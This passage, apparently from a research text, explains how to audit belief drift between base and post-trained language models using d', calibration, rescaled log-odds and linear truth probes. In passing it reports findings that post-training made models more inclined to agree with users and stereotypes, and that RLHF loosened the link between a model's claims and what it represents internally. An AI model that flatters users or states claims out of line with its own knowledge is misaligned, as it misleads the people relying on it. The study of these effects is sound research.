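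A model's general tendency to favour one answer is hardest to spot when every item in a test has the same correct answer. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four base models on human preferences and reported that they had become more biased but better at ethics. In the bias test, the models said whether they agreed with stereotypes, and the share of "Yes" answers rose from under 40 to over 80 percent. In the ethics test, they said whether an action was morally wrong. All the actions were wrong, and the share of "No" answers fell from 57 to about 39 percent. A general shift towards "Yes" would produce both results without any change in the models' views. Li and colleagues suspect that training made the models more inclined to agree with users. They could have tested this by adding morally acceptable actions to the ethics test, so that the correct answer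 was sometimes "No".

Laubrock tested whether d' and c change independently in practice. He told the models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts in a study were by an AI, which should change how readily they answer "AI" but not how well they tell the texts apart. Across all conditions, c moved by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards "AI". The average change in d' was 0.14, in no consistent direction. So d' is fairly robust to such changes in the prompt, but not completely. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two versions therefore means little if their prompts also differed.

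### Two judgments that moved in opposite directions

Laubrock applied these measures to the negated sentences about cities and to 748 pairs of affirmative statements on diverse facts. The values are sensitivities with the plain prompt:

| Model | Negated, base | Negated, post-trained | Diverse facts, base | Diverse facts, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
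| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06* | 3.46 | 0.81* | 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97* | 4.54 | 1.64* | 1.97 |

*These base models put only 18 to 32 percent of their probability on the two answer words.

After post-training, scores on negated statements rose a lot for the models that had judged them badly and fell slightly for OLMo 3. Scores on diverse facts changed little in most model families. If post-training had simply made the models better at answering true-or-false questions, both of OLMo 2's scores should have risen, but only its score on negated statements did.

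An unchanged d' doesn't show that every belief stayed the same. If the post-trained model correctly ranks 40 pairs that the pretrained model got wrong, but misranks 40 others that the pretrained model got right, d' will hardly change. The auditor should therefore also list the pairs that switched and check whether they share a topic.

The other judgment was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.34, from slightly above chance to below it, and it fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model family and text type.

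Scores below chance can arise when a model consistently applies a rule that doesn't fit the material. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of an AI, but in this collection the human messages had more long words. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between average word length and the "AI" answer rose from −0.04 to +0.24 with post-training. The fall in sensitivity could therefore reflect a changed belief about what AI writing looks like, which would be a kind of belief drift, or only a change in readout, and the answers to this one question aren't enough to tell which.

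### What a single prompt would have shown

Laubrock repeated the authorship comparison with a paraphrased prompt and with the question placed before the text. The average change over all three wordings was −0.29, close to the original result, but the individual combinations were much less stable, and only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with every wording. Moving the question changed the measured effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, while the average size of the effect was 0.43.

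Six of the decreases with the original prompt remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, but three of these disappeared with another wording. For Qwen3 on the newspaper segments, the change was −0.65 with the original prompt (95 percent interval from −0.93 to −0.42) and +0.04 with the question placed first. The interval shows how much the result might vary with other texts, but not with other prompts.

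The improvement in judging negated statements after post-training held up better when the prompt was reworded, although the base models' scores depended heavily on the wording. When Laubrock put the statement before the question, the OLMo 2 base model's score fell from 0.80 to −0.14 and the Apertus base model's from −0.88 to −2.13, but both models still scored above 3.4 after supervised fine-tuning.

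An auditor who used a single prompt could have reported, depending on the wording, that post-training damaged Qwen3's judgment of newspaper texts or that it had no effect. Either report would have been misleading about the model, even though it was accurate for that prompt. A finding about a particular model and topic should have the same direction under every wording, and the report should give the result for each one. If the direction varies, the auditor can safely make a claim only about the average.

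### Differences in format

If the base model gets a plain prompt and the post-trained model gets its chat template, any difference between their answers may come from the format. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 3 Think scored +0.39 with the plain prompt and −0.32 with its template, while its base model scored +0.01. Post-training seems to have improved this judgment when the post-trained model gets the plain prompt and harmed it when the model gets its template, although with the plain prompt it barely reached the 30 percent threshold.

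An identical plain prompt removes this problem but can put the post-trained model at a disadvantage, because it was trained with a template. Villuri and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-0.6B. The base version reached an AUC of 0.91 with a plain completion prompt. The post-trained version reached 0.89 with its template but only 0.60 with the plain prompt. An auditor who used only the plain prompt would have concluded that post-training had destroyed most of the ability. But the larger Qwen3-4B scored 0.98 with the plain prompt.

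To test whether an unfamiliar prompt format explains the difference, an auditor can run the post-trained version with both the plain prompt and the chat template. In Laubrock's authorship study, the post-trained models scored lower on average than the base models with either format. The drop was larger with the chat template, at about 0.44, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain it.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B using the same prompt wording, but keeps the chat template for the instruction-tuned model. Any difference between their answers therefore can't come from the wording, though it could come from the template.

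The order of the options can also cause errors, especially with base models. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89 percent of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. Swapping the order moved the base model's criterion by 3.11 on average, but the post-trained version's by only 0.16. An auditor who used a single order could easily mistake this drop in sensitivity to order for a change in the model's view of the messages.

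The answer words should carry their ordinary meaning. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, its AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model separated the conclusions that followed from those that did not almost perfectly, but swapped the letters. A negative d' can therefore come from mixed-up labels. Mixed-up labels are ruled out for Apertus, because its base model judged the plain sentences about cities almost perfectly with the same words, "True" and "False".

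### Refusals, hedges and continued documents

The log-odds compare two answer words even if the model is likely to write something else. A post-trained model that starts with a hedge may put most of its probability on "It" or "This", and a base model may continue the prompt as if it were a worksheet. In both cases the two answer probabilities have a low sum, and the most likely next words show which problem it is. In the Gemma 3 base models, most of the probability went to words other than the two answers, so the apparent gains of these models are weak evidence.

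An average can hide refusals on only a few topics, so the auditor should also compare the sum for each statement. If the sum drops after post-training only for medical claims, for example, the model has probably become less willing to answer medical questions, and the auditor should analyze its log-odds on those claims separately.

Scoring written answers instead can understate a model's accuracy when its responses don't follow the expected format. Qwen3-8B answered the logic problems in free text, and 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Villuri and colleagues counted these as errors, so its accuracy was 85 percent, below the smaller Qwen3-4B's 93 percent. When they compared only the probabilities of the two words, Qwen3-8B scored higher, at 94 percent to 92.

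Ending the prompt with "Answer:" makes a base model more likely to continue with an answer. The auditor should also sample a few dozen continuations and read them, because a model that goes on to write more quiz questions may still have written "True" or "False" first. If the model also gets easy control statements right with the same prompt, it is at least treating the text as a question.

### What examples in the prompt can teach

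Researchers often place a few solved examples before the question so that a base model answers in the right form, but the examples can also change what the auditor wants to measure. With four worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic problems rose from 50 to 82 percent. Villuri and colleagues found that its AUC barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89, while its lean towards "YES" disappeared. If only the base model gets such examples, the prompt alone may make the two versions differ in their lean.

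Examples can also teach the answer itself. Laubrock used this to test whether the poor authorship judgments came from a mistaken idea of AI writing that correct information could fix. He placed 2, 8 or 16 correctly labeled texts before each question, half of them written by people. For the chat messages, he took the examples from different authors than the text being judged. He also alternated the label of the last example there, because it tends to influence models' answers.

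Two examples hardly helped. With 16, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The base and post-trained versions both improved, so part of the problem was a mistaken idea that they shared. But in all five pairs that Laubrock could compare, the post-trained version was still less sensitive than its base model. On the chat messages, the base version of Gemma 3 4B reached +0.48 and the post-trained version only −0.27. This result doesn't rule out that post-training had given the models a firm belief, because 16 short texts may be too few to correct one.

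For OLMo 2, adding examples to the prompt reversed the comparison. Without them, post-training seemed to have improved the model's judgment of the chat messages, from −0.07 to +0.28. With 16 examples, the base model scored higher because it learned more from the prompt, gaining 0.55 while the post-trained model gained 0.01. An audit of existing beliefs should therefore use no examples in its main comparison. If a base model can't answer without them, both versions should get the same examples, on unrelated subjects, with balanced and varied labels.

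### TruthfulQA before and after post-training

TruthfulQA has long been the standard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its 817 questions include why chameleons change color, for which the popular answer, camouflage, counts as false. Li and colleagues used it to test three Pythia models and Llama-7B. They trained the models on about 100,000 examples of preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning), then applied one of two kinds of preference optimization. Accuracy fell by a quarter on average, as in a drop from 40 to 30 percent, for example. Most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning.

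The design controlled for some of the confounds. Li and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they knew exactly how the versions differed, and they gave no examples in the prompt. They also checked that the base models could follow the instruction to repeat one of the four or five options. The smallest did so in 92 percent of cases, and Llama-7B always did. Failures to do so would have lowered the base scores, so they can't explain the decline.

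The study doesn't report the same check for the trained models. An assistant that explained the matter in its own words instead of repeating an option would have lost points without holding a false view. The study also reports no log-odds and no test with the options in a different order. The answers could also be hard to grade. In the paper's sample answer, the model wrote the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

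Newer comparisons found the opposite. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. In English, the average probability assigned to correct answers rose from 45 percent in the base models to 58 percent in the instruction-tuned ones. When a second model graded written answers, the average score rose from 46 to 77 percent. The instruction-tuned model scored higher on both measures in all six pairs. These results need not conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who trained older models on a single public dataset, while the newer instruction-tuned models went through their developers' own, much more extensive post-training.

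Prompt format also confounds this comparison, because the instruction-tuned models received the examples as a conversation, while the base models received them as plain questions and answers. One of the six examples is another confound. It asks for the square root of a banana and gives the reply "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. Base models gave this reply instead of a real answer more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English, which made them look more truthful in those three languages.

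People who read 100 English answers from each version of Llama 3 70B judged nearly all of them informative, so evasive answers are unlikely to explain the gain in English. They judged 36 of the base model's answers truthful and 67 of the instruction-tuned model's. In Basque, the number of truthful answers fell from 54 to 48. This difference is too small to be reliable with 100 questions, but it gives no sign that the English improvement carried over.

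The benchmark's creators also believe that post-training helps. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) note in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. They wrote the post in response to a flaw in the multiple-choice test. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), had shown in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent accuracy without seeing the questions. The sample question in Li and colleagues' paper suggests how. Its three wrong options all claim that the living outnumber the dead, so the correct option stands out.

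Evans and colleagues therefore introduced a version of the test with one correct and one incorrect answer of similar format and length. Some clues remain, however. According to *Judging by the Cover*, a simple statistical model can still distinguish true answers from false ones using six surface features, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the word count. Post-training may well make a model prefer hedged sentences, which would raise its score even if its beliefs had not changed. An auditor can check this by showing the two answers without the question to both the pretrained and post-trained models. If post-training increases the preference for true answers just as much without the question as with it, the improvement comes from style.

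Multiple-choice questions can also miss a change in what a model says in open-ended answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims matched the information it had about the facts, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The value fell from 0.58 to 0.27 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, and the answers indicated that it had not become correspondingly confused about the facts. Comparing log-odds alone could have missed most of this change, so an audit should include some open questions as well as multiple-choice ones.

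## Telling a changed belief from changed confidence

Post-training often makes a model's answers more extreme. A model that gave "True" a probability of 62 percent may give it 88 percent afterwards, and its probabilities for nearly every other statement can become more extreme too. An auditor who looks at only one claim could mistake this general rise in confidence for a stronger belief in that claim. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to know what each version's probabilities mean, which depends on how the developers trained it.

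### Why a "yes" can stop being a probability

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives 70 percent, 70 percent should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

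ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. If a model gave every answer 90 percent confidence and got 70 percent of them right, its ECE would be 0.20.

Next-word training pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose the training text contains many questions that the model can't tell apart, and the answer to 70 percent of them is "yes". If the model assigns "yes" a probability of p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7.

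Now suppose the developers give the model one point for each correct answer instead. The average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The best strategy is therefore to say "yes" every time, although the evidence is no better than before. Similarly, someone in a quiz who is 70 percent sure that Bokaro is in India will answer "India" every time, rather than seven times out of ten.

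Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps the probability below 1. With a penalty of strength β, the best strategy has log-odds equal to the old log-odds plus the difference in average reward divided by β. In the example, with β = 0.2, the log-odds rise from 0.85 to 0.85 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.85, and the probability of "yes" rises from 70 to about 95 percent.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account. If a model were right only 60 percent of the time when it was 70 percent confident, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss, and next-word training should already have made that adjustment. The argument applies only to questions like those in the training data, and only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. It extends to supervised fine-tuning,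 which uses the same loss, but not to preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The early evidence came from multiple-choice tests. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest base models, with up to 52 billion weights, were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing all their log-odds by the same number, a temperature of 2.5, largely corrected this on three different tests.

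OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same pattern. The pretrained model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and post-training made its calibration much worse. But the two versions had about the same average score on the multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. Post-training changed the model's confidence a lot without much changing the knowledge these exams could measure.

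Newer studies extend this to answers in the model's own words. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one Mistral 7B lineage, the base model and the fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version further trained with direct preference optimization.

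Base models were also less well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify, so the models looked underconfident. An auditor who lets only one version reason could not separate this effect from that of post-training.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *BaseCal*. They had three post-trained models answer trivia questions and measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The calibration error was 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.21 for OLMo 2 7B. When they fed the same answers to the base models and used those models' probabilities instead, the errors fell to 0.03, 0.11 and 0.03. Since the answers were identical, accuracy can't explain the difference. But base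 models' probabilities are not a perfect reference, since their calibration errors were between 0.23 and 0.32 on a harder set of questions.

Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal states to those of the base model. Passing the mapped states through the base model's output layer gave errors of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.03. The post-trained models therefore still contained much of the information behind the earlier, better calibrated confidence, so a change in how they report confidence is more likely than a loss of information.

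### Confidence in words

A post-trained model can also say how sure it is. This stated confidence need not agree with its token probabilities, and in OLMo 2 the two moved in opposite directions during post-training. The values are Tan and colleagues' calibration errors on the trivia questions:

| OLMo 2 7B after | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 |
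| preference optimization | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| reinforcement learning | 0.212 | 0.205 |

An auditor would conclude that calibration got worse from stage to stage if they used only token probabilities, and that it improved if they used only stated confidence. Tan and colleagues suspect that stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions. If so, it is a poor measure for comparing a base model with an assistant, because a base model may put any plausible number after "Confidence:". It is more useful for comparing later checkpoints with each other.

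A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The auditor should therefore give both versions the claim as a plain statement, without attributing it to anyone.

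Post-training does not always make a model overconfident. *CALIBER* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers and for calibrated confidence both before and after it reasons. This seems hard to do well. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that adding a calibration score directly to the reward for long answers gives a weak signal that often fails to generalize. Where developers have used such methods, a drop in stated confidence may be an intended result of training, and it is weak evidence that the model's belief about any particular claim has changed.

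### The scale of the log-odds

The two versions may use different scales for their log-odds, which complicates a true-or-false audit. Laubrock measured how much the log-odds varied among texts of the same class, such as texts written by people. The standard deviation was between 0.21 and 0.53 nats in the base models and between 0.61 and 2.89 nats in the post-trained ones. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so adding one nat to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

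An invented example shows what this can do. The claim is that chameleons change color mainly for camouflage, which is false, and the control statements are other false claims about animals:

| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "True" for the chameleon claim | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average log-odds of the control statements | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the control statements | 0.4 | 1.6 |
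| Chameleon claim in standard deviations | 1.25 | 1.25 |

After post-training, the probability of "True" for this popular misconception rises from 62 to 88 percent, counting only the two answer words. The differences in log-odds between all the statements also become four times as large. Dividing the claim's log-odds by the spread across statements in the same version gives the same value before and after post-training, so the apparent drift disappears.

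This division can also hide a real change. If post-training taught a model a great deal about animals, that knowledge would spread out its log-odds and justify its higher confidence. The auditor should therefore check whether accuracy or sensitivity on the control statements rose along with the spread. In the authorship study, sensitivity fell on average while the spread grew, so better knowledge of the texts is unlikely to explain the growth.

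### How far a known piece of evidence moves the answers

Laubrock's prompts that gave the share of AI-written texts as 20 or 80 percent also offer a direct test of the scale. For an ideal observer, the log-odds that a text is by an AI are the sum of two parts, one from the stated share and one from the text itself. Changing the share leaves the second part alone, so the log-odds of every text should rise by the same amount:

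ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats

The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats on average, or 6 to 51 percent of the ideal amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. At the upper end, the information multiplied the odds by more than 50,000 when it should have multiplied them by 16. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, moved by 1.21 nats, about as much as its base model. The shift also varied much more from text to text in the post-trained models, whereas for an ideal observer it would not vary at all.

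If log-odds were degrees of belief, the same information would shift them by about 2.77 nats in both versions. Neither version shifted by that amount, so a log-odds value of 2.0 in one can't be equated with 2.0 in the other. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point rather than a norm, because an observer may have good reasons to give a stated share less weight.

The prompt may partly explain why the base models' shifts were small even though other studies found base models well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues placed five solved examples before each question. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with examples, and that without them, base models typically gave a probability near 50 percent that their own answers were true. An audit that leaves out examples, for the reasons given earlier, will probably get log-odds close to zero from the base model.

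A difference in scale explains only part of the result. Measured in standard deviations of each model's log-odds, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones. It still grew in five families, but fell from 3.3 to 2.0 in OLMo 3 Think. The shift also depended on wording, and in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B it was 5.61 nats instead of 10.65 when the sentence named the share of human texts first. With this wording, the shift in standard deviations grew from 0.8 to 4.2 in Gemma 3 4B but not in OLMo 2, where it went from 2.5 to 2.4. Some post-trained models may therefore give extra weight to a number in the instructions, in addition to being more confident in general.

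### Looking for a confidence dial inside the model

If one mechanism in the network set the overall scale of the token scores, an auditor could measure it in both versions and undo the difference. Entropy neurons, units in the last layer that have large weights but hardly favor any token over another, are an obvious candidate. They act through the normalization step before the output, where they can shrink all the token scores together. Like a higher temperature, this makes the model less certain without changing which token ranks first.

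Du and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, they picked the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. In each of five comparisons, the base and post-trained versions had eight to ten of these neurons in common, with almost the same properties. They concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But they compared the neurons' weights, so earlier layers might still activate the same neurons more or less strongly after post-training. For now, the auditor has to correct for the difference in confidence by rescaling the model's outputs.

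### Correcting for the scale

The correction that requires the fewest assumptions uses only the order of the statements. AUC and d' already do this for a whole set. For a single claim, the auditor can count how many control statements have lower log-odds. In the chameleon example, if the control values form a bell curve, the claim would rank above about 179 of 200 controls in both versions. Stretching or shifting the log-odds doesn't affect ranks as long as all statements stay in order. Ranks also can't reveal a change that moves the claim and its controls together, such as a new tendency to accept any statement about animals.

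Rescaling gives something closer to a probability. The auditor takes control statements with known answers and, for each version separately, finds the temperature that makes its probabilities fit those answers best. If this gave 0.5 for the base model and 2 for the post-trained one, the chameleon claim would have corrected log-odds of 1.0 in both, or 73 percent. A temperature can't remove an overall lean towards "True", so the auditor should also fit a constant and subtract it, which can change the verdict. If the post-trained model's controls had averaged 0.8 instead of 0, the claim would be only (2.0 − 0.8)/1.6 = 0.75 standard deviations above them, down from 1.25, and the apparent rise would become a fall.

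Rescaling assumes that one temperature suits every statement, which may not hold. In the reward example above, log-odds of 0.85 more than tripled, but the same formula would only about double the log-odds of a statement that starts at 99 percent. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and applied it to another, the calibration error was 0.089 higher on average than on the original set. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the sets. Wording can also affect the comparison, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model. The auditor should therefore fit the temperature on matched controls, using log-odds averaged over several wordings.

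An auditor who has no answer key can fit the post-trained model's temperature to the base model's probabilities. A method by Luo and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues used for comparison, fits only on questions where both versions choose the same answer. On MMLU it lowered the calibration error of OLMo 2 from 0.25 to 0.06. In an audit, the fit must leave out the claims under test, or it will absorb some of the drift.

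The last correction subtracts the shift in control facts unrelated to post-training. Suppose that, after rescaling, the log-odds of a group of medical claims rose by 0.9 and those of matched control facts rose by 0.7. Only the remaining 0.2 might be drift. The comparison assumes that both groups would have moved equally if the fine-tuning data had contained nothing about medicine. That assumption fails if the developers trained the model to be especially cautious about health, because caution could lower the log-odds of medical claims without changing the model's beliefs about them. Such caution can't be distinguished from a changed belief using log-odds alone.

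## Probing both versions for represented truth

The auditor can use the model's internal states as evidence alongside its answers. The auditor trains a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on these states to tell true statements from false ones. But a probe can also sort statements by their wording, their familiarity, or the word the model is about to write, so the auditor has to rule out these explanations for its results.

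### Building the probe

In Llama 3.1 8B, each internal state consists of 4,096 numbers. The auditor runs the model on statements with known answers and records the state at the same layer and the same point in the prompt each time. The simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

t = (1/n₁) · Σ h(true statement) − (1/n₀) · Σ h(false statement)

Here h is the recorded state, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false statements. Researchers call t the truth direction. The auditor scores a new statement by multiplying each number in its state by the corresponding number in t and adding the products, written h · t. A higher score means the state is more like those of the true statements.

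Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It searches for weights w and a constant b that make

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

fit the known answers as well as possible. It can allow for numbers that rise and fall together, which the difference of averages ignores, but it also has more freedom to fit accidents of the training set. A penalty on large weights limits this.

High accuracy on the training statements doesn't show that a probe has found truth. With 4,096 numbers per state and only 1,496 sentences, a linear classifier can usually separate the sentences perfectly under any labels, even random ones. The auditor therefore tests the probe on statements left out of training, keeping both sentences of a pair on the same side of the split. A stricter test holds out a whole topic. Du and colleagues trained on five of six sets of statements, which covered cities, Spanish–English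 translations, inventors, animal classes, chemical symbols and general facts, and tested on the sixth. A probe that had learned something specific to city names would have failed on chemical symbols.

### New probes, transferred probes and angles

With two versions of a model, the auditor can make three comparisons:

| Comparison | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| New probes | Train and test a separate probe within each version | Do the states of each version contain information about truth? |
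| Probe transfer | Train a probe on one version and apply it unchanged to the other | Does the same pattern still separate true from false? |
| Angle | Compute the angle between the two truth directions | How far has the pattern turned? |

Du and colleagues made all three for Llama 3.1 8B, using the difference of averages at the last position of the prompt. The values are percentages of statements that the probe classified correctly:

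| Held-out topic | Base probe on base states | Post-trained probe on post-trained states | Base probe on post-trained states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Translations | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| General facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

The base model's probe did about as well on the post-trained model's states as the post-trained model's own probe, with differences ranging from −2.3 to +3.8 points. For a version with only supervised fine-tuning, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points. The versions' truth directions were also very similar. Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Mistral 7B.

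The row for cities shows why relying only on new probes can mislead. Their accuracy rose from 81 percent in the base model to 95 percent in the post-trained one, but the base model's probe scored 96 percent on the post-trained states. The pattern it had learned was still there and separated the statements better than before, so the gain need not mean that post-training taught the model geography. Part of the gain may come from the threshold. The probe has no constant term, so shifting all states along t can change its accuracy without changing the order of the statements. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order.

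The same technique found a difference for refusal, which matters because a test that always found similarity would be uninformative. Du and colleagues subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones, and the refusal directions of the base and post-trained models were very different. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction to its states made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8 percent. The method can therefore detect at least a large change. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests to begin with, and it is hard to estimate a direction for something a model rarely does.

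If a truth probe transfers successfully between the two versions, the auditor can use it to measure both. Individual beliefs can still change while the truth direction stays stable, just as they can while d' stays the same. To detect such a change, the auditor compares where the individual claim falls along the direction in each version.

### Truth that the answers did not show

Laubrock trained new logistic regression probes on both versions in six model families, using the state at the last position, two thirds of the way up the network. For the negated sentences about cities, the probes reached the maximum sensitivity of 4.54 in all six base models. The probes for the post-trained versions also reached the maximum in four families and came just below it in OLMo 3 Think (4.31) and Gemma 3 4B (4.34). The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models had answered the same sentences badly despite these probe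 results, so their better answers after post-training look like a change in reporting. However, probes already at the maximum can't show an improvement and could easily miss a small loss.

On the affirmative statements about diverse facts, the probes' sensitivity was between 1.82 and 2.28 in the base models and between 1.64 and 2.26 in the post-trained ones. The base models' answers were already nearly as sensitive as their probes (1.79 against 2.15 for OLMo 2, for example), so post-training had little unused information to bring out. This probably explains why the answers changed so little. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, where sensitivity fell from 1.61 to 1.34 for the answers and from 1.89 to 1.64 for the probe. When both fall, the model may have lost some of what it represented, and an auditor should look for the statements responsible.

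### The negation trap

Laubrock also trained a probe on plain sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones in the same checkpoint. In the base models, the probe scored a randomly chosen false sentence higher than a randomly chosen true one more than 80 percent of the time, with a sensitivity of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave a sensitivity of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

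The new probes separated the negated sentences perfectly even before fine-tuning. Without that result, an auditor might wrongly conclude from the numbers above that the base models held reversed beliefs about cities and that fine-tuning corrected them. A simplified model with two numbers in each state shows how both results can be true. Suppose the first number is +a if the city and country belong together and −a if they don't, and the second is +b if the sentence is true and −b if it is false.

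| Sentence | First number | Second number | Score from a probe trained on plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | +a | +b | a² + b² |
| Bokaro is in China | −a | −b | −a² − b² |
| Bokaro is not in China | −a | +b | b² − a² |
| Bokaro is not in India | +a | −b | a² − b² |

In plain sentences the two numbers always have the same sign, so the difference of averages points along (a, b). In negated sentences they have opposite signs. Along that direction, a true negated sentence scores b² − a² and a false one scores a² − b², which is the wrong order whenever a is larger than b. The sign of the second number still matches the truth of every sentence, however small b is, and a probe trained on negated sentences would find it.

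This fits Laubrock's interpretation. In the base models, the direction he found with plain sentences encoded whether city and country belong together, regardless of negation. In the simplified model, fine-tuning would have strengthened the representation of truth relative to that of belonging. Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers followed this direction sentence by sentence, so the direction is only a likely explanation for their mistakes.

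Training on all four kinds of sentence fixes this. Belonging then cancels out, and the average state is (0, b) for true sentences and (0, −b) for false ones. None of the six topics in Du and colleagues' transfer test was a set of negated sentences, so their results don't show whether the direction that survived post-training represents truth or something that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences.

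### Where in the prompt to record the state

In Laubrock's authorship task, the model reads a text and then a question about who wrote it. He trained probes on one version of the model and tested them on the other, at the positions of the text and at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

At the text positions, the transferred probes lost at most 0.15 in sensitivity on average at any depth of the network. This test was easy to pass for the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, because most of the probes were at their maximum. On the chat messages, which were more informative, sensitivity was between 1.30 and 2.48, and no model lost more than 0.16.

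At the last position, the loss grew with depth. In the upper third of the network, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 for authorship and 0.5 to 1.1 for the other judgments, including the truth of statements. The negated sentences in OLMo 2 were an exception and showed no loss in the upper layers. In four of the six families, new probes also detected less information at the last position after post-training, on at least one collection of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell by 0.90. Post-training had therefore rearranged the information at this position and, in some models, removed part of it.

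An auditor who had recorded only the text positions would have concluded that post-training left the representation alone, while an auditor who had recorded only the last position would have concluded that post-training reorganized it. The states at the text positions have to support whatever question comes later. The state at the last position has to produce the next word, and in the upper layers much of it probably concerns that word. Post-training changes how a model answers, so the last state can change while the model's view of the text stays the same. A probe's failure to transfer at the text positions would therefore be much better evidence of belief drift than a failure at the last position.

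For a short statement, the auditor should record the state at the last word or the period after it, because a state before "India" can't reflect whether "Bokaro is in India" is true. Laubrock stored the states for the truth judgments only at the last position of the prompt, so his direct comparison of the two places covers only authorship.

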